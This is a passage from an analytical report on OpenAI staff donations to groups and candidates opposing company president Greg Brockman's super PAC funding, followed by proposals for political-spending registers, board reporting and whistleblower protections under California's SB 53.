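By then some employees had made their own donations. In July WIRED reported that seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC set up partly to counter Leading the Future. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports another $200,000, which one employee gave to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Alex Bores. Federal records confirm $405,000 of the roughly $415,000 total, and the other $10,000 is based on what Guardrails Alliance told WIRED.

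Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave 96% of the $415,000, with $200,000 going to each group. He told WIRED that his four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. His gift to Guardrails Alliance made up more than a quarter of the $741,778 it had raised by the end of June.

Gifts to candidates are a better measure of how many employees objected, because the law caps them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that 16 OpenAI employees gave a total of $86,000 to Bores and 17 gave a total of $93,000 to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Fearn puts staff donations to Bores, Wiener and a third candidate, Manny Rutinel, at about $220,000. Including the gifts to the two super PACs, the total is roughly $635,000, about one-fortieth of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. The total may be higher, because Public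 First Action does not name its donors and its co-founder Brad Carson says they include OpenAI employees.

Transformer's tracker page lists $12.6 million in federal donations by OpenAI's employees, but $12.5 million of that is Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future. Almost all of the other money on the page went to Bores and Wiener.

The donors were a small minority of OpenAI's staff, and many of them worked on safety, so their gifts do not show what most employees thought. Their names, job titles and employer are on the public record, where their managers can see them. California law gives them some protection by barring employers from controlling employees' politics or threatening to fire them over it. OpenAI also says its employees are free to donate. Sneha Revanur of Encode told Fearn that the donations suggested staff felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

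Staff at other companies had less reason to oppose their leaders. Mission Local found that Anthropic's employees and Dario Amodei funded the same side. Google DeepMind's employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, but $250,000 of that came from one engineer, who gave it to Public First.

### Whether staff changed Brockman's mind

Lovely credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down, and Brockman's Slack message supports this. In it, he apologised to colleagues for the trouble the group had caused them and said he had no plans to give more. According to Stan, Guardrails Alliance also attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but as a rival of Leading the Future, it has an interest in claiming a victory.

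Leading the Future told The New York Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. It had not arrived when employees met Lehane in May, so that meeting cannot have caused the original delay. Earlier complaints from staff might have caused it, but the published accounts do not date any complaint that early. Brockman may also have had his own doubts, since he said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Yildirim describes a wider backlash, which could have influenced Brockman as much as anything his colleagues said.

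Employees' objections probably led Brockman to decide against making a payment that was already late, and made it harder for him to give again quietly. Whether he would have paid without those objections is unknown. He gave employees "distraction" as a reason, so he may still believe in the group's aims.

The staff had unusual bargaining power. Zhao Li of New York University, who studies corporate politics, told Mission Local that such workers have "talent that's hard to replace". Most employees could not expect their company's president to apologise to them over a political donation. Even so, Leading the Future kept the first $25 million, and Bores lost his primary less than two weeks after Brockman's message.

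Pressure from staff also depended on disclosure. OpenAI's employees knew whom to confront because Leading the Future had named Brockman as a backer and reported his gift. They had no comparable record for Build American AI, so they could ask whether OpenAI had paid it but could not check the answer.

### Letting staff see the spending

A company could give every employee access to a register that lists its payments to political groups and trade associations and its positions on bills. If OpenAI had kept one, its staff could have checked Nathan Leamer's claim that the company was funding his work.

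The register would leave out personal gifts like Brockman's unless senior executives had to report those too. Large gifts to super PACs are already public, so this requirement would mainly add gifts to nonprofits. Executives might still object that their politics are private, but the company could limit the requirement to gifts to groups that work on AI policy.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some lobbying confidential. A company may publicly oppose a clause that it would accept in a compromise, and lawmakers who knew this would have little reason to offer anything better. This is a good argument for leaving negotiating plans out of the register until the bargaining is over, but a much weaker one for hiding payments the company has already made.

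A register open to thousands of people would almost certainly leak, so a company should treat every entry as public. Some companies might respond by routing more money through trade associations, so the register would have to include dues and describe what the associations lobbied for.

### Reporting to the board

Ordinary managers cannot overrule a company's president or its chief lobbyist, so complaints about political work need to reach the directors. The quarterly reports under SB 53 are a model for this because they can bypass an accused officer. A company could use the same channel for complaints about lobbying that contradicts its public positions, without waiting for a new law. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability told Fearn that boards should also consider how executives' personal giving affects the company's reputation when it overlaps with the company's business.

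Directors might read a complaint and decide that the contradictory lobbying is good for the company, and the public would never know. But the directors could not later claim that nobody had told them. A written complaint would also make it easier for the employee to prove retaliation, provided that company policy or the law protected the complaint.

### Protecting reports of false statements

California could amend SB 53 to protect employees who tell the attorney general that their company has made a materially false public statement about its political spending. The protection would work best for claims that are either true or false, such as "We have never funded this group".

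Even factual denials can be hard to judge. In May OpenAI told WIRED, in substance, that it had given Leading the Future no support, although Lehane had advised on the group's creation. An employee who knew about his advice could reasonably have thought the denial was false, and OpenAI could have replied that it meant only financial support. A law that protected any report made with reasonable cause would cover the employee's report without requiring a court to decide who was right.

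Punishing the company for the statement would be legally riskier, because the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects even some deliberate lies. A rule against dismissing the employee would restrict the company's speech much less. That rule would still not help Patel, since Pell said nothing false. The register and the reporting line to the board would be more useful in cases of lawful but contradictory lobbying.

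Employees may also leak selectively for political reasons. An employee who had given $7,000 to Bores might leak an embarrassing company memo a week before his primary and withhold another that made the company look better. An Anthropic employee who disliked regulation could selectively leak the company's plans for Public First Action. Protecting reports to directors and the attorney general, but not leaks to the press, would reduce this risk.

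The danger is that a confidential report may have no effect. SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports from California's public records law and requires the attorney general to publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. As a compromise, the EU directive lets people go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action, usually within three months. An election might be over by then, which would frustrate an honest employee but also remove much of the incentive for a partisan leak.
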